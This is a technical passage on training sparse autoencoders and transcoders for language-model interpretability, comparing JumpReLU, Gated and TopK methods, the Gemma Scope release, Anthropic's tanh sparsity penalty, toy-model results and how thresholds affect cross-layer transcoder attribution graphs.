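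The ratings rule out a large difference between the architectures but not a moderate one. Each architecture received 135 ratings, so chance alone could produce a gap of about ten percentage points between two of them.

The second study covered 154 SAEs and 1,000 latents from each. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote an explanation of each latent based on text where the latent was active, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The mean correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but this difference was far smaller than the variation between latents within each architecture. Lieberum and colleagues reported the same data a month later and saw little difference between the three architectures.

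The automated scores have two weaknesses. Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same sequences it had used to write the explanation, although it did not see the true activations while predicting. An explanation could therefore score well without applying to new text. The study also pooled SAEs with very different L0 values. Latents from a randomly initialised SAE scored markedly worse, so the scores do measure something, but even those latents had a mean correlation clearly above zero.

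### The verdict and later comparisons

Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU SAEs a "mild improvement" over existing methods, citing their fidelity results and more efficient training. They had tested only one model in detail, although preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave similar results. They also doubted how well their interpretability measures reflect usefulness in practice.

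Later comparisons don't all give the same ranking. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained seven types of SAE on identical data and tested them on eight measures. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best fidelity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the differences among these four mostly disappeared.

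Differences in training length may explain the reversal between JumpReLU and TopK. The SAEBench runs used 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many as the 2024 tests, and users of the original JumpReLU method have reported that L0 hardly falls before about a billion tokens. The learning rate and batch size also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) finds a similar problem with Gated and TopK SAEs, where comparisons differ in how they match widths, measure fidelity and treat dead latents.

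In other tests, JumpReLU matched or beat BatchTopK. *SynthSAEBench* found the two roughly equal in reconstruction and latent quality on synthetic data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained both on Gemma 2 2B for a billion tokens and compared them using sparse probing, which tests how well a handful of latents predict a labelled concept. They behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. The paper suggests that JumpReLU's separate thresholds can stay near the right value for each latent even when the overall L0 is too high.

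Fidelity also doesn't reliably predict how useful an SAE is for other purposes. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs, which train each of several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, had lower fidelity than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on most tests of whether latents separate one concept from another. The 2024 curves are good evidence that SAEs with a learned threshold and an L0 penalty can reconstruct activations as well as the alternatives did at the time, but they can't show that the resulting latents are more useful.

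### Latents active on more than 10% of tokens

The main side effect was that some latents were active very often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how often each latent was active over 10,000 sequences. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and JumpReLU SAEs had no more of these than TopK SAEs. At a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at higher L0. At an L0 of about 70, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had a small separate cluster of very frequent latents. The Gated SAE had no such cluster, but it had extra latents with frequencies between 1% and 10%.

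A likely cause is that the L0 penalty is the same for every active latent, however strongly it activates. If activations vary strongly along some direction on most tokens, a latent for that direction removes a large error each time and adds only $\lambda$ to the loss. The L1 penalty in a Gated SAE grows with activation strength, so it penalizes such a latent heavily. Like the L0 penalty, TopK does not penalize activation strength, which fits the finding that it produces the same cluster.

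These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, even in the SAEs with the highest L0. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, aimed to keep the share below 2%. But even a share as small as 0.06% can account for a noticeable part of L0. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it amounts to about 78 latents. If each is active on at least 10% of tokens, together they contribute about eight or more of the active latents on an average token in an SAE with an L0 of 100.

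Frequent latents also tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs. The human study was unlikely to detect this problem, because a random sample of 135 JumpReLU latents would contain, on average, fewer than 0.1 very frequent ones.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the loss could remove these frequent latents, but warned that removing them might lower JumpReLU's fidelity towards that of Gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage measured in 2024 came from allowing frequent latents. Gemma Scope 2 later added a penalty to remove them.

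Whether frequent latents are a defect is still disputed. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied them mainly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one experiment, they removed the directions of the frequent latents at layer 25 from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer frequent latents, which did not happen when they removed the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents. The frequent latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations, although the Gated results show that the training method affects how an SAE represents it.

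Many frequent latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to cover a direction along which the model's activations take both signs. Sun and colleagues linked some latents to the position of a token in its sentence or paragraph, and others to the model's uncertainty about the next token. At layer 25, 21 of them promoted or suppressed tokens with a particular first letter. These were 20% of the frequent latents at that layer, which implies about 105 frequent latents in a dictionary of some 16,000, or 0.6%. The 0.06% from Gemma 2 9B therefore doesn't apply generally. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent latents and suspected that some are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts.

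### The Gemma Scope release

Lieberum and colleagues used essentially the same recipe for Gemma Scope. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, and more than 30 million latents in total. Many of the latents probably overlap, so the total is not a count of distinct concepts.

| Gemma 2 model | Latents per SAE | Layers and sites | Training tokens |
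|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16K | all 26 layers, three sites | 4 billion |
| 2B | 65K | all 26 layers, three sites | 8 billion |
| 2B | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | layer 12, residual stream | 8 billion |
| 2B | 1M | layers 5, 12 and 19, residual stream | 16 billion |
| 9B | 16K | all 42 layers, three sites | 4 billion |
| 9B | 131K | all 42 layers, three sites | 8 billion |
| 9B | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | layer 20, residual stream | 8 billion |
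| 9B | 1M | layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 16 billion |
| 27B | 131K | layers 10, 22 and 34, residual stream | 8 billion |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 16K, 131K | layers 9, 20 and 31, residual stream | 4 and 8 billion |

The three sites are the residual stream after the MLP, the MLP output after its normalisation, and the combined output of the attention heads before the final linear map.

To cover a range of L0 values, the team trained an average of about five SAEs for each combination of model, width, layer and site, each with a different value of $\lambda$. The bandwidth, learning rate and starting threshold were the same in every run. Users choose among the finished SAEs by their measured L0. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the SAEs of different widths, except the million-latent ones, were trained with the same values of $\lambda$ so that researchers can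 study the effect of width separately.

Because of the sweep, the team also stored the activations on disk, so that they could train SAEs at other sparsity levels without running Gemma again. They estimated that storing the activations was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Eight billion tokens from one site and layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. In their announcement, Lieberum and colleagues said the project used about 15% of the compute it took to train Gemma 2 9B.

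The Gemma Scope evaluation used the same measure of added loss. Wider SAEs added less loss at a given L0. Most latents became rarer as width increased from 16K to 524K, but the group of very frequent latents was present at every width. Among the datasets tested, added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. A likely reason for the Europarl result is that the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit precision made almost no difference, which helps when running many SAEs at once.

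The SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on the instruction-tuned version. The team generated 1,024 responses with the instruction-tuned model and reconstructed its activations using the base model's SAEs. The added loss was almost as low as with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model itself, but the gap in reconstruction error was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific concepts that the base SAEs miss but that have little effect on predicting the next token.

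Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents. Larger dictionaries had better fidelity and automated interpretability scores, but they did worse on tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts and showed more feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general latent, such as one for words beginning with S, stays off on some of those words because a more specific latent already covers them. Almost all the SAE types in the main benchmark showed the same pattern, so the L0 penalty is unlikely to be the cause.

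### The Gemma 2 2B transcoders

Gemma Scope also included the first transcoders trained with this recipe, a set for the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents each. The transcoders read the residual stream after the normalisation that precedes the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues trained them in the same way as the SAEs on MLP outputs, except that they did not initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder or subtract the decoder bias from the input. Both steps make sense in an SAE because its input and output belong to the same space, which is not true of a transcoder.

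The team also scaled the transcoder data differently, dividing both the input and the target by the root mean square length of the input. This gave the inputs a root mean square length of one, as in the SAEs, so the bandwidth kept roughly the same meaning, but the length of the targets still varied between layers. In a layer with small MLP outputs, the squared errors are small, so a given $\lambda$ is a heavier penalty relative to them than in a layer with large outputs. The same $\lambda$ can therefore have different effects in an SAE and a transcoder, and in transcoders at different layers.

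Lieberum and colleagues listed four possible reasons why these transcoders added more loss than SAEs at the same L0, when those of Dunefsky and colleagues had not:

- Transcoders may not work as well as SAEs on larger models or on newer designs such as Gemma's gated MLPs.
- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders.
- One of the two implementations may contain an error.
- Other recent improvements in training may have favoured SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues had used a low learning rate and no method for preventing dead latents.

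A later experiment makes the first two explanations less convincing as complete accounts. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both kinds of network with TopK on Pythia-160M, a small model without gated MLPs. With 32 active latents, the transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23% and the SAE by 1.10%. With 64, the figures were 1.46% and 0.79%. The exact numbers deserve some caution, because more active latents should have improved the transcoder's fidelity. Still, a transcoder can do worse than an SAE even when neither uses JumpReLU and the model is small and has no gated MLPs. This fits the fourth explanation best, because Dunefsky and colleagues had found no such gap on other Pythia models with the older ReLU and L1 method.

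Paulo and colleagues also found that transcoder latents were easier to explain than SAE latents. In one automated test, a language model used the explanation of a latent to judge whether that latent was active in a piece of text. Its accuracy was 78.7% for the transcoder and 70.2% for the SAE, both with 32 active latents.

They then reduced the loss by adding a skip connection, a learned linear map from the transcoder's input to its output. With few latents active, an ordinary transcoder can represent only a simple linear map on any one token, and the skip connection supplies the rest. On Gemma 2 2B, with 131,072 latents and 32 active, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. They did not train an ordinary transcoder on Gemma, so they did not directly repeat Gemma Scope's comparison. But the result makes it unlikely that Gemma's MLPs are simply unsuited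 to transcoders.

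## Anthropic's tanh penalty and gradients to every parameter

In the recipe behind Gemma Scope, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 keeps JumpReLU and the surrogate gradient for the threshold, but it replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function of their strengths. The encoder and decoder then get a sparsity gradient too. For an input $x$ and a target $y$, which are the same in an SAE, the loss is

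$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = \|y - \hat{y}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right) + \lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}\left(\theta_i - f_i(x)\right)\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the squared error and the second is the sparsity penalty, with a recommended scale $c$ of 4. The third is the "pre-act loss", a very small penalty on inactive latents meant to prevent dead latents. Anthropic's team had not tested each of these choices separately.

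### The decoder-norm factor

The product $f_i\|d_i\|$, or effective activation, is the length of the vector that a latent adds to the reconstruction. The factor $\|d_i\|$ keeps the rescaling that can lower an L1 penalty from lowering this one. Without it, dividing an activation of 1 by ten and making the decoder direction ten times as long would lower the penalty from $\tanh(4) = 0.999$ to $\tanh(0.4) = 0.38$.

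After training, Anthropic rescales each latent's decoder direction to length one and multiplies the latent's encoder weights and bias by the direction's original length. The threshold needs the same multiplication, because otherwise the conversion would change which latents are active, but the published list of conversions omits it.

llamascopium's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, the documentation of an open-source training library, gives the same reason for including the decoder length. The library multiplies the pre-activation by the decoder length before the activation function and divides by it afterwards, so a JumpReLU threshold and its window apply to the effective activation. In Anthropic's equations they apply to the raw pre-activation. For a latent whose decoder direction has length 0.5, a window of width 2 therefore covers a range of only 1 in effective activation.

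### Between L1 and L0

For small values, $\tanh(u)$ is close to $u$, so the penalty on a weak activation is nearly proportional to its strength, as with L1. For large values, $\tanh(u)$ is close to one, so the penalty is nearly constant, as with L0. With $c = 4$, effective activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 give penalties of 0.38, 0.96 and 0.999.

The slope of the penalty at an effective activation $a$ is $c\,(1 - \tanh^2(ca))$. With $c = 4$, it is 3.4 at 0.1, 0.28 at 0.5 and 0.005 at 1. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore pushes weak activations down strongly and barely changes strong ones.

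The earlier one-latent example shows how the tanh penalty affects shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.4$, L1 reduces a true strength of 2 to 1.8 and a true strength of 0.5 to 0.3. The tanh penalty leaves the first at 2, to six decimal places, and reduces the second to zero. An L0 penalty would have the same optimum as tanh in both cases. It would set the strength of 0.5 to zero because doing so adds only 0.25 to the error and removes a penalty of 0.4.

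The recommended settings put most useful activations on the flat part of the curve. Anthropic scales each dataset so that the average activation vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of entries. For $n = 2304$, that length is 48. If 100 orthogonal latents contributed equally to such a vector, each would have a strength of 4.8, where the slope of the curve is practically zero.

The note suggests a $\lambda_S$ of about 20. Suppose an isolated latent has a strength of 3 on some token. It reduces the squared error by 9 and adds 20 to the penalty, so turning it off would lower the loss. But the tanh is flat at 3, so the encoder gets no gradient to reduce the activation. If the threshold is below 2, the token also lies outside the window of width 2, so the threshold gets no gradient from it either. $\lambda_S$ therefore lacks the simple break-even meaning that $\lambda$ has under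 the L0 penalty, because the gradient can fail to turn off a latent even when doing so would lower the loss.

### What reaches the encoder and the threshold

Anthropic's equations give JumpReLU its ordinary derivative with respect to the pre-activation, which is one above the threshold and zero below it. For an active latent, the sparsity gradient at the pre-activation is therefore

$$\lambda_S\,c\,\|d_i\|\,\left(1 - \tanh^2(c\,f_i\,\|d_i\|)\right)$$

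and for an inactive latent it is zero. The encoder's sparsity signal comes entirely from the slope of the tanh, on tokens where the latent is already active.

With $\lambda_S = 20$ and a decoder direction of length one, this gradient is about 68 at an activation of 0.1, 5.7 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 1. The gradient of the reconstruction loss pushes the other way, and its size is twice the remaining error along the decoder direction. To hold an activation at 0.1, that error would have to be 34, most of the length of a typical activation vector in the example above. Very weak activations therefore shrink quickly, and a latent turns off once its pre-activation falls below the threshold.

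The decoder vectors also receive a sparsity gradient because the penalty includes their lengths. This gradient shortens the vectors of weakly active latents and has almost no effect on those of strongly active ones.

The threshold still learns through a pseudo-derivative, but the tanh changes the result. When a threshold rises past a token's pre-activation, the penalty on that token falls by $\tanh(c\,\theta\,\|d\|)$. An accurate surrogate gradient should reproduce this drop. Backpropagation instead multiplies the pseudo-derivative by the slope of the penalty at the latent's current output, which is zero just below the threshold and $\theta$ just above it. With $c = 4$ and a decoder direction of length one, the contributions (in units of $\lambda_S/\varepsilon$) are as follows:

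| Threshold | Actual drop in penalty | Token just below | Token just above | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.005 | 2.00 |

If tokens lie evenly on both sides, the average is close to the actual drop for thresholds up to about 0.5, but at a threshold of 1 it is twice the actual drop. Most of the pressure to raise a high threshold comes from tokens on which the latent is already off.

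The penalty in the note contains $|f_i|$, and the absolute value can change the gradient even though $f_i$ is never negative. Common automatic differentiation libraries set the derivative of $|f|$ to zero at $f = 0$, so code that copies the equation literally would lose the gradient contribution of every token on which the feature is below its threshold.

Anthropic stores the logarithm of the threshold, $t = \log\theta$, and gives $-\theta/\varepsilon$ as the derivative with respect to $t$. In the original derivation, this is the derivative with respect to $\theta$, and the chain rule would add another factor of $\theta$ to get the derivative with respect to $t$. *Sparse but Wrong*, which follows Anthropic's method, also gives $-\theta/\varepsilon$ as the derivative with respect to the threshold. Both versions have the same sign, but at a threshold of 0.1 Anthropic's is ten times larger than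 the one with the extra factor. Adam, the optimiser in Anthropic's recipe, should cancel much of the difference because it rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients.

### The pre-act loss and the starting point

As printed, the pre-act loss can't revive every dead latent. It contains the activation $f_i$, which is zero for an inactive latent, so each inactive latent adds $\lambda_P\,\theta_i\|d_i\|$ to the loss however far its pre-activation is below the threshold. The gradient lowers the threshold and shortens the decoder direction but never reaches the encoder. A latent whose pre-activations are all negative would stay dead, because the threshold can't fall below zero.

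*Sparse but Wrong* uses the pre-activation instead:

$$\lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}\left(\theta_i - \pi_i(x)\right)\|d_i\|$$

The penalty on an inactive latent is now proportional to the gap between its pre-activation and its threshold. The gradient lowers the threshold, raises the encoder bias, and turns the encoder direction towards the current input. This matches the name of the term and is very probably what Anthropic meant. The paper describes the penalty as applying to dead latents, although the sum in its formula covers all latents. Anthropic describes a signal on every token where a latent is inactive.

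A latent active on one token in 10,000 is inactive on the other 9,999, so the pre-act loss acts on it thousands of times for each time the reconstruction error does. Anthropic therefore scales the loss's coefficient down by roughly the typical activation frequency and uses $\lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$. Even a gradient this small can move a dead latent, because Adam enlarges the steps of parameters whose gradients are consistently small. It has little effect on an active latent, whose other gradients are far larger.

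The team reports that the pre-act loss was extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. It also considers the starting encoder biases important, and uses a sample of data to set each one so that about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start of training. That is about 8% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, whereas the Google recipe starts with about half of all latents active.

The starting thresholds are less clear. The note initializes $t$ to 0.1, and since $t$ is the logarithm of the threshold, the threshold would start at $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the documentation for the widely used open-source library SAELens, instead takes 0.1 as the threshold itself.

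On either reading, the thresholds receive a gradient from the first training step. If the dictionary is 16 times as wide as the activation vector, Anthropic's initialisation gives each encoder direction a length of about 0.04. A latent's pre-activations then vary by about 0.04 if the data have no preferred direction. The window extends 1 on each side of the threshold, so it covers nearly every token for nearly every latent. The average over such a wide window is a poor estimate of what happens at the threshold, but it has little noise.

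Anthropic also raises $\lambda_S$ from zero to its final value over the whole run, while Google's team does so over the first 10,000 steps. Anthropic's batches hold 32,768 tokens, eight times as many as Google's, and its learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training.

### Conflicting reports about encoder gradients

Anthropic presents sending gradients to every parameter as a deliberate departure from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Rajamanoharan has said that his team also tried adding pseudo-derivatives to train the other parameters, but that this worked less well than training the thresholds alone.

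The two reports conflict less than they seem to. Google's L0 penalty does not depend on how strongly a latent activates, so the only way to send its gradient to the encoder is to give the step function a surrogate derivative with respect to the pre-activation. Whether a latent is active depends only on $\pi_i - \theta_i$, so raising the pre-activation has the same effect on the count as lowering the threshold, and the extra pseudo-derivative would be $+k(\pi_i - \theta_i)$. Anthropic's equations contain no such term. The note's remark that gradients flow through the straight-through estimator to all parameters could describe one, but the printed derivative is the ordinary one. If the code matches the equations, Google's team tested a different gradient from the one Anthropic uses.

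Noise may explain why the extra pseudo-derivatives did badly. The gradient for a threshold averages one number per token in the window. For an encoder direction, each of those tokens would instead contribute a multiple of its whole activation vector, which has thousands of entries. With Google's narrow window, a rare latent's encoder would occasionally get a large, nearly random gradient. By contrast, the slope of the tanh gives a gradient on every token where the latent is weakly active, without estimating a density.

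Google's team also tried larger batches and momentum (a running average of recent gradients), both part of Anthropic's recipe. Neither helped noticeably when the number of tokens was held constant, so these two differences are unlikely to explain much of the contrast between the recipes.

Outside the two companies, David Chanin, the first author of *Sparse but Wrong*, found Anthropic's version much easier to use. He had seen the slow start described earlier with Google's version, which he had also never got to work in a toy model. Anthropic's version behaved like ordinary L1 training. L0 responded when he changed the sparsity coefficient, and training did not need unusually many tokens.

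### Toy models with a known L0

The toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, use data whose underlying concepts are known. The main toy model represents 50 concepts as orthogonal directions in a 100-dimensional space. The concepts are randomly correlated, and their frequencies range from 5% to 34.5% of samples. On average 11 are present at once, so an ideal SAE would have an L0 of 11.

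Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's method at a range of sparsity coefficients. L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of coefficients instead of falling steadily as the coefficient rose. They attribute this to the training method.

A penalty close to L0 should produce a plateau on data like these. A concept's strength is exactly zero when the concept is absent and usually well above zero when it is present, so any coefficient large enough to remove spurious activations but too small to outweigh real ones gives the same L0. ReLU SAEs trained with L1 also settle at the right L0 in toy models, and Chanin found that they do so more consistently, so the result doesn't show that tanh or encoder gradients are needed. Language models may also lack a clear gap between present and absent concepts, in which case L0 would change more gradually with the coefficient.

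Training an SAE with the wrong L0 can harm its latents in ways that reconstruction error does not reveal. The paper trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same toy data with an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE built from the true directions, also limited to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. With too few latents allowed to be active, the trained SAE mixed correlated concepts into each latent, so one active latent could stand in for several.

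An example from the paper's proof shows why this lowers the error. Suppose concept A is present alone on 40% of samples, A and B are present together on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. Each has strength 1, and only one latent may be active. A latent that points exactly along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an expected error of 0.4. Tilting the latent towards B, with weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, adds some error in the first group but removes most of the error in the second. The expected error falls to about 0.15. At an L0 below the true value, the worse dictionary can therefore have the lower reconstruction error.

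It also matters whether training approaches the final L0 from above or below. A BatchTopK SAE whose L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 learned the correct directions, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end. Anthropic's schedule approaches from above because it starts with thousands of active latents and a penalty of zero. That may be one of its advantages, although the paper tested this only with BatchTopK, and the Google recipe also starts with far too many active latents.

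### Sparse probing on Gemma 2 2B

*Sparse but Wrong* compared JumpReLU and BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values up to about 3,000, and JumpReLU did better at high L0. The JumpReLU SAEs used Anthropic's values for $c$, $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda_P$, but they had no learning-rate decay, and the sparsity coefficient reached its full value after 100 million tokens. The probing benchmark has more than 100 classification tasks, and each classifier could use 16 latents.

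The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, so JumpReLU's lead was at most a few hundredths. Both methods did best at an L0 in the low hundreds. The paper estimates that the right L0 for this layer is about 200 to 250 and notes that most open SAEs it surveyed have an L0 below 100. Much of JumpReLU's advantage therefore lies well above the recommended L0. With JumpReLU, a poorly chosen coefficient does less harm, which is useful when the right L0 is unknown.

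The thresholds from these runs are some of the best evidence that the encoder gradients have an effect. In the Google recipe, the penalty can reduce L0 only by raising thresholds. In these runs, JumpReLU SAEs with a lower L0 had lower thresholds and encoder biases, on average, than those with a higher L0. Something other than the thresholds must have turned latents off, and a sparsity gradient that pushes pre-activations down would do that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that gradients to all parameters let training adjust an SAE's thresholds and encoder together, which is not possible in BatchTopK because its cut-off gets no gradient. They also found that thresholds varied more between latents at higher L0, as expected if different latents need different cut-offs.

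The paper includes no SAEs trained with Google's original JumpReLU method, so its results don't compare that method with Anthropic's. BatchTopK differs from Anthropic's JumpReLU in its activation function, penalty and method for reviving dead latents, so even the probing result can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### A wider window as an alternative explanation

Chanin's experience does compare the two JumpReLU recipes, but several settings changed together. SAELens supports both and gives an example configuration for each. Both examples use a sparsity coefficient of 5 and scale activations in the same way as Anthropic, so the other values are directly comparable:

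| Setting | Anthropic's tanh penalty | Google's L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth ε | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Starting threshold | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pre-act loss coefficient | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | not set |
| Warm-up of the sparsity coefficient | whole run | not set |
| Learning-rate decay | last 20% of training | not set |

A window of 0.01 could by itself make L0 slow to respond. The window in the tanh example is 200 times as wide, and Google's original bandwidth of 0.001 for Gemma 2 2B corresponds to about 0.05 on this scale, which is five times as wide. The documentation recommends at least two billion training tokens for the L0 penalty. If L0 has not fallen by the end of training, it suggests first increasing the bandwidth, then the starting threshold.

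Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later did this themselves in *SynthSAEBench*. Their synthetic data contain 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. The average activation has a length of 28, almost exactly $\sqrt{768}$, so the scale matches Anthropic's. They trained JumpReLU SAEs with the original Google procedure but set both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 1.0. An automatic controller adjusted the sparsity coefficient during training to reach a chosen L0.

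With these settings, the JumpReLU SAEs that roughly matched BatchTopK needed only 200 million samples and had few dead latents. The procedure used no tanh penalty and sent no sparsity gradient to the encoder, so neither is necessary for fast training on data of this kind. A bandwidth of 1.0 is half of Anthropic's and 100 times the value in the SAELens example for the L0 penalty.

This makes the wider window a strong candidate for much of the improvement Chanin saw when he switched recipes. The synthetic data are easier than a language model's activations, though, because most concepts are either absent or present at a strength of around 4 to 5, so a wide range of thresholds works. The controller may also have helped by raising the coefficient whenever L0 was too high. The lower thresholds in the sparser Gemma SAEs suggest that the encoder gradients also matter, at least for how an SAE becomes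 sparse. Training SAEs with each penalty on the same language model, at the same bandwidth, would separate the effect of the encoder gradients from that of the window.

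## The sparsity penalty in cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU and the tanh penalty to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose latents can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. A latent can therefore have many decoder vectors, and the penalty has to combine their lengths into one number. With Anthropic's formula, each additional layer a latent writes to adds little to the penalty, and often almost nothing. This produces shorter circuits, but critics argue that it also favors CLTs that leave out steps the model really takes.

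### Encoders, decoders and losses

Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The latents at layer $\ell$ have activations

$$f^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x^\ell\right)$$

and the CLT predicts each MLP output from the latents of all layers up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,f^{\ell'}$$

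In a model with $L$ layers, a latent at the first layer has $L$ decoder vectors and a latent at the last layer has one, so the average is about $L/2$. A latent's vectors can point in different directions, and there is some evidence that they need to. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a related network, the crosscoder, to reconstruct the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model at once. They found that most latents' decoder directions drifted substantially from layer to layer.

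CLT training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,f_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all the latent's decoder vectors. If each latent had only one decoder vector, the sparsity loss would be the tanh penalty from Anthropic's January recipe. All layers have to train together because the error at each layer depends on the latents of every earlier layer.

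### The cost of writing to more layers

Suppose a latent writes to $K$ layers and each of its decoder vectors has length $r$. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{Kr^2} = r\sqrt{K}$, so the penalty for an activation $f$ is $\lambda\tanh(c\,f\,r\sqrt{K})$. The table gives this penalty in units of $\lambda$ for $c = 4$, the scale Anthropic recommended in January. The last column shows the penalty for using a separate latent for each layer.

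| Strength written to each layer ($f \times r$) | One latent, one layer | One latent, 16 layers | 16 latents, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 6.08 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 15.99 |

The penalty on a very weak latent is about four times as large when it writes to 16 layers as when it writes to one, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$. Once the tanh saturates, the penalty is one unit per latent, however many layers it writes to.

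The reconstruction loss, by contrast, counts a latent's contribution separately at every layer. If a saturated latent removes a squared error of $(fr)^2$ at each of $K$ layers, it lowers the total error by $K(fr)^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it breaks even when $fr = \sqrt{\lambda/K}$. This favors early latents, which can contribute to more layers. In a model with 16 MLP layers, a first-layer latent that contributes equally to all of them can break even at a quarter of the $fr$ that a last-layer latent needs.

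In Anthropic's earlier crosscoder experiments, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues added the lengths of the decoder vectors instead. For $K$ vectors of length $r$, the sum is $rK$, while the joined vector has length $r\sqrt{K}$. Suppose a latent's existing decoder vectors have a joined length of 1 and training adds a vector of length 0.1 at a new layer. The sum rises by 0.1, but the joined length rises by only about 0.005. Penalizing the sum therefore favors dropping a latent's decoder vectors at layers where it contributes little, while penalizing the joined length hardly does.

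They preferred the sum for finding latents that belong to particular layers, but noted that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents in the whole model. The number of active latents matters more for circuit tracing, because each active latent on each token is a potential node in the graph.

### Thresholds in an attribution graph

An attribution graph for a prompt starts from a version of the model in which the CLT replaces the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues add the CLT's reconstruction errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, so that this version matches the original model's activations exactly on that prompt. The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents, the errors and the likely output tokens.

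With these parts frozen, the pre-activation of a latent $t$ is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}, \qquad A_{s\to t} = f_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

For a source latent $s$, the weight $w_{s\to t}$ measures how strongly the decoder vectors of $s$, at all layers before $t$, feed into the encoder direction of $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Each contribution $A_{s\to t}$ is an edge in the graph. The latent $t$ appears in the graph only if its pre-activation exceeds its threshold.

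Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and incoming edges of 1.1, 0.7 and −0.4. The edges sum to a pre-activation of 1.4, which is above the threshold, so the latent appears in the graph with an activation of 1.4. JumpReLU subtracts nothing from the pre-activation, so the edges fully account for the activation. But they don't predict the effect of removing one of them. Removing the 0.7 edge lowers the pre-activation to 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 1.4 to zero, a drop twice the size of the edge.

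Now suppose that another active latent contributes an edge of −0.6. The pre-activation is then 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the latent is off. By default the graph omits both the inactive latent and the edge that turned it off, so a researcher cannot tell from the graph that any suppression took place.

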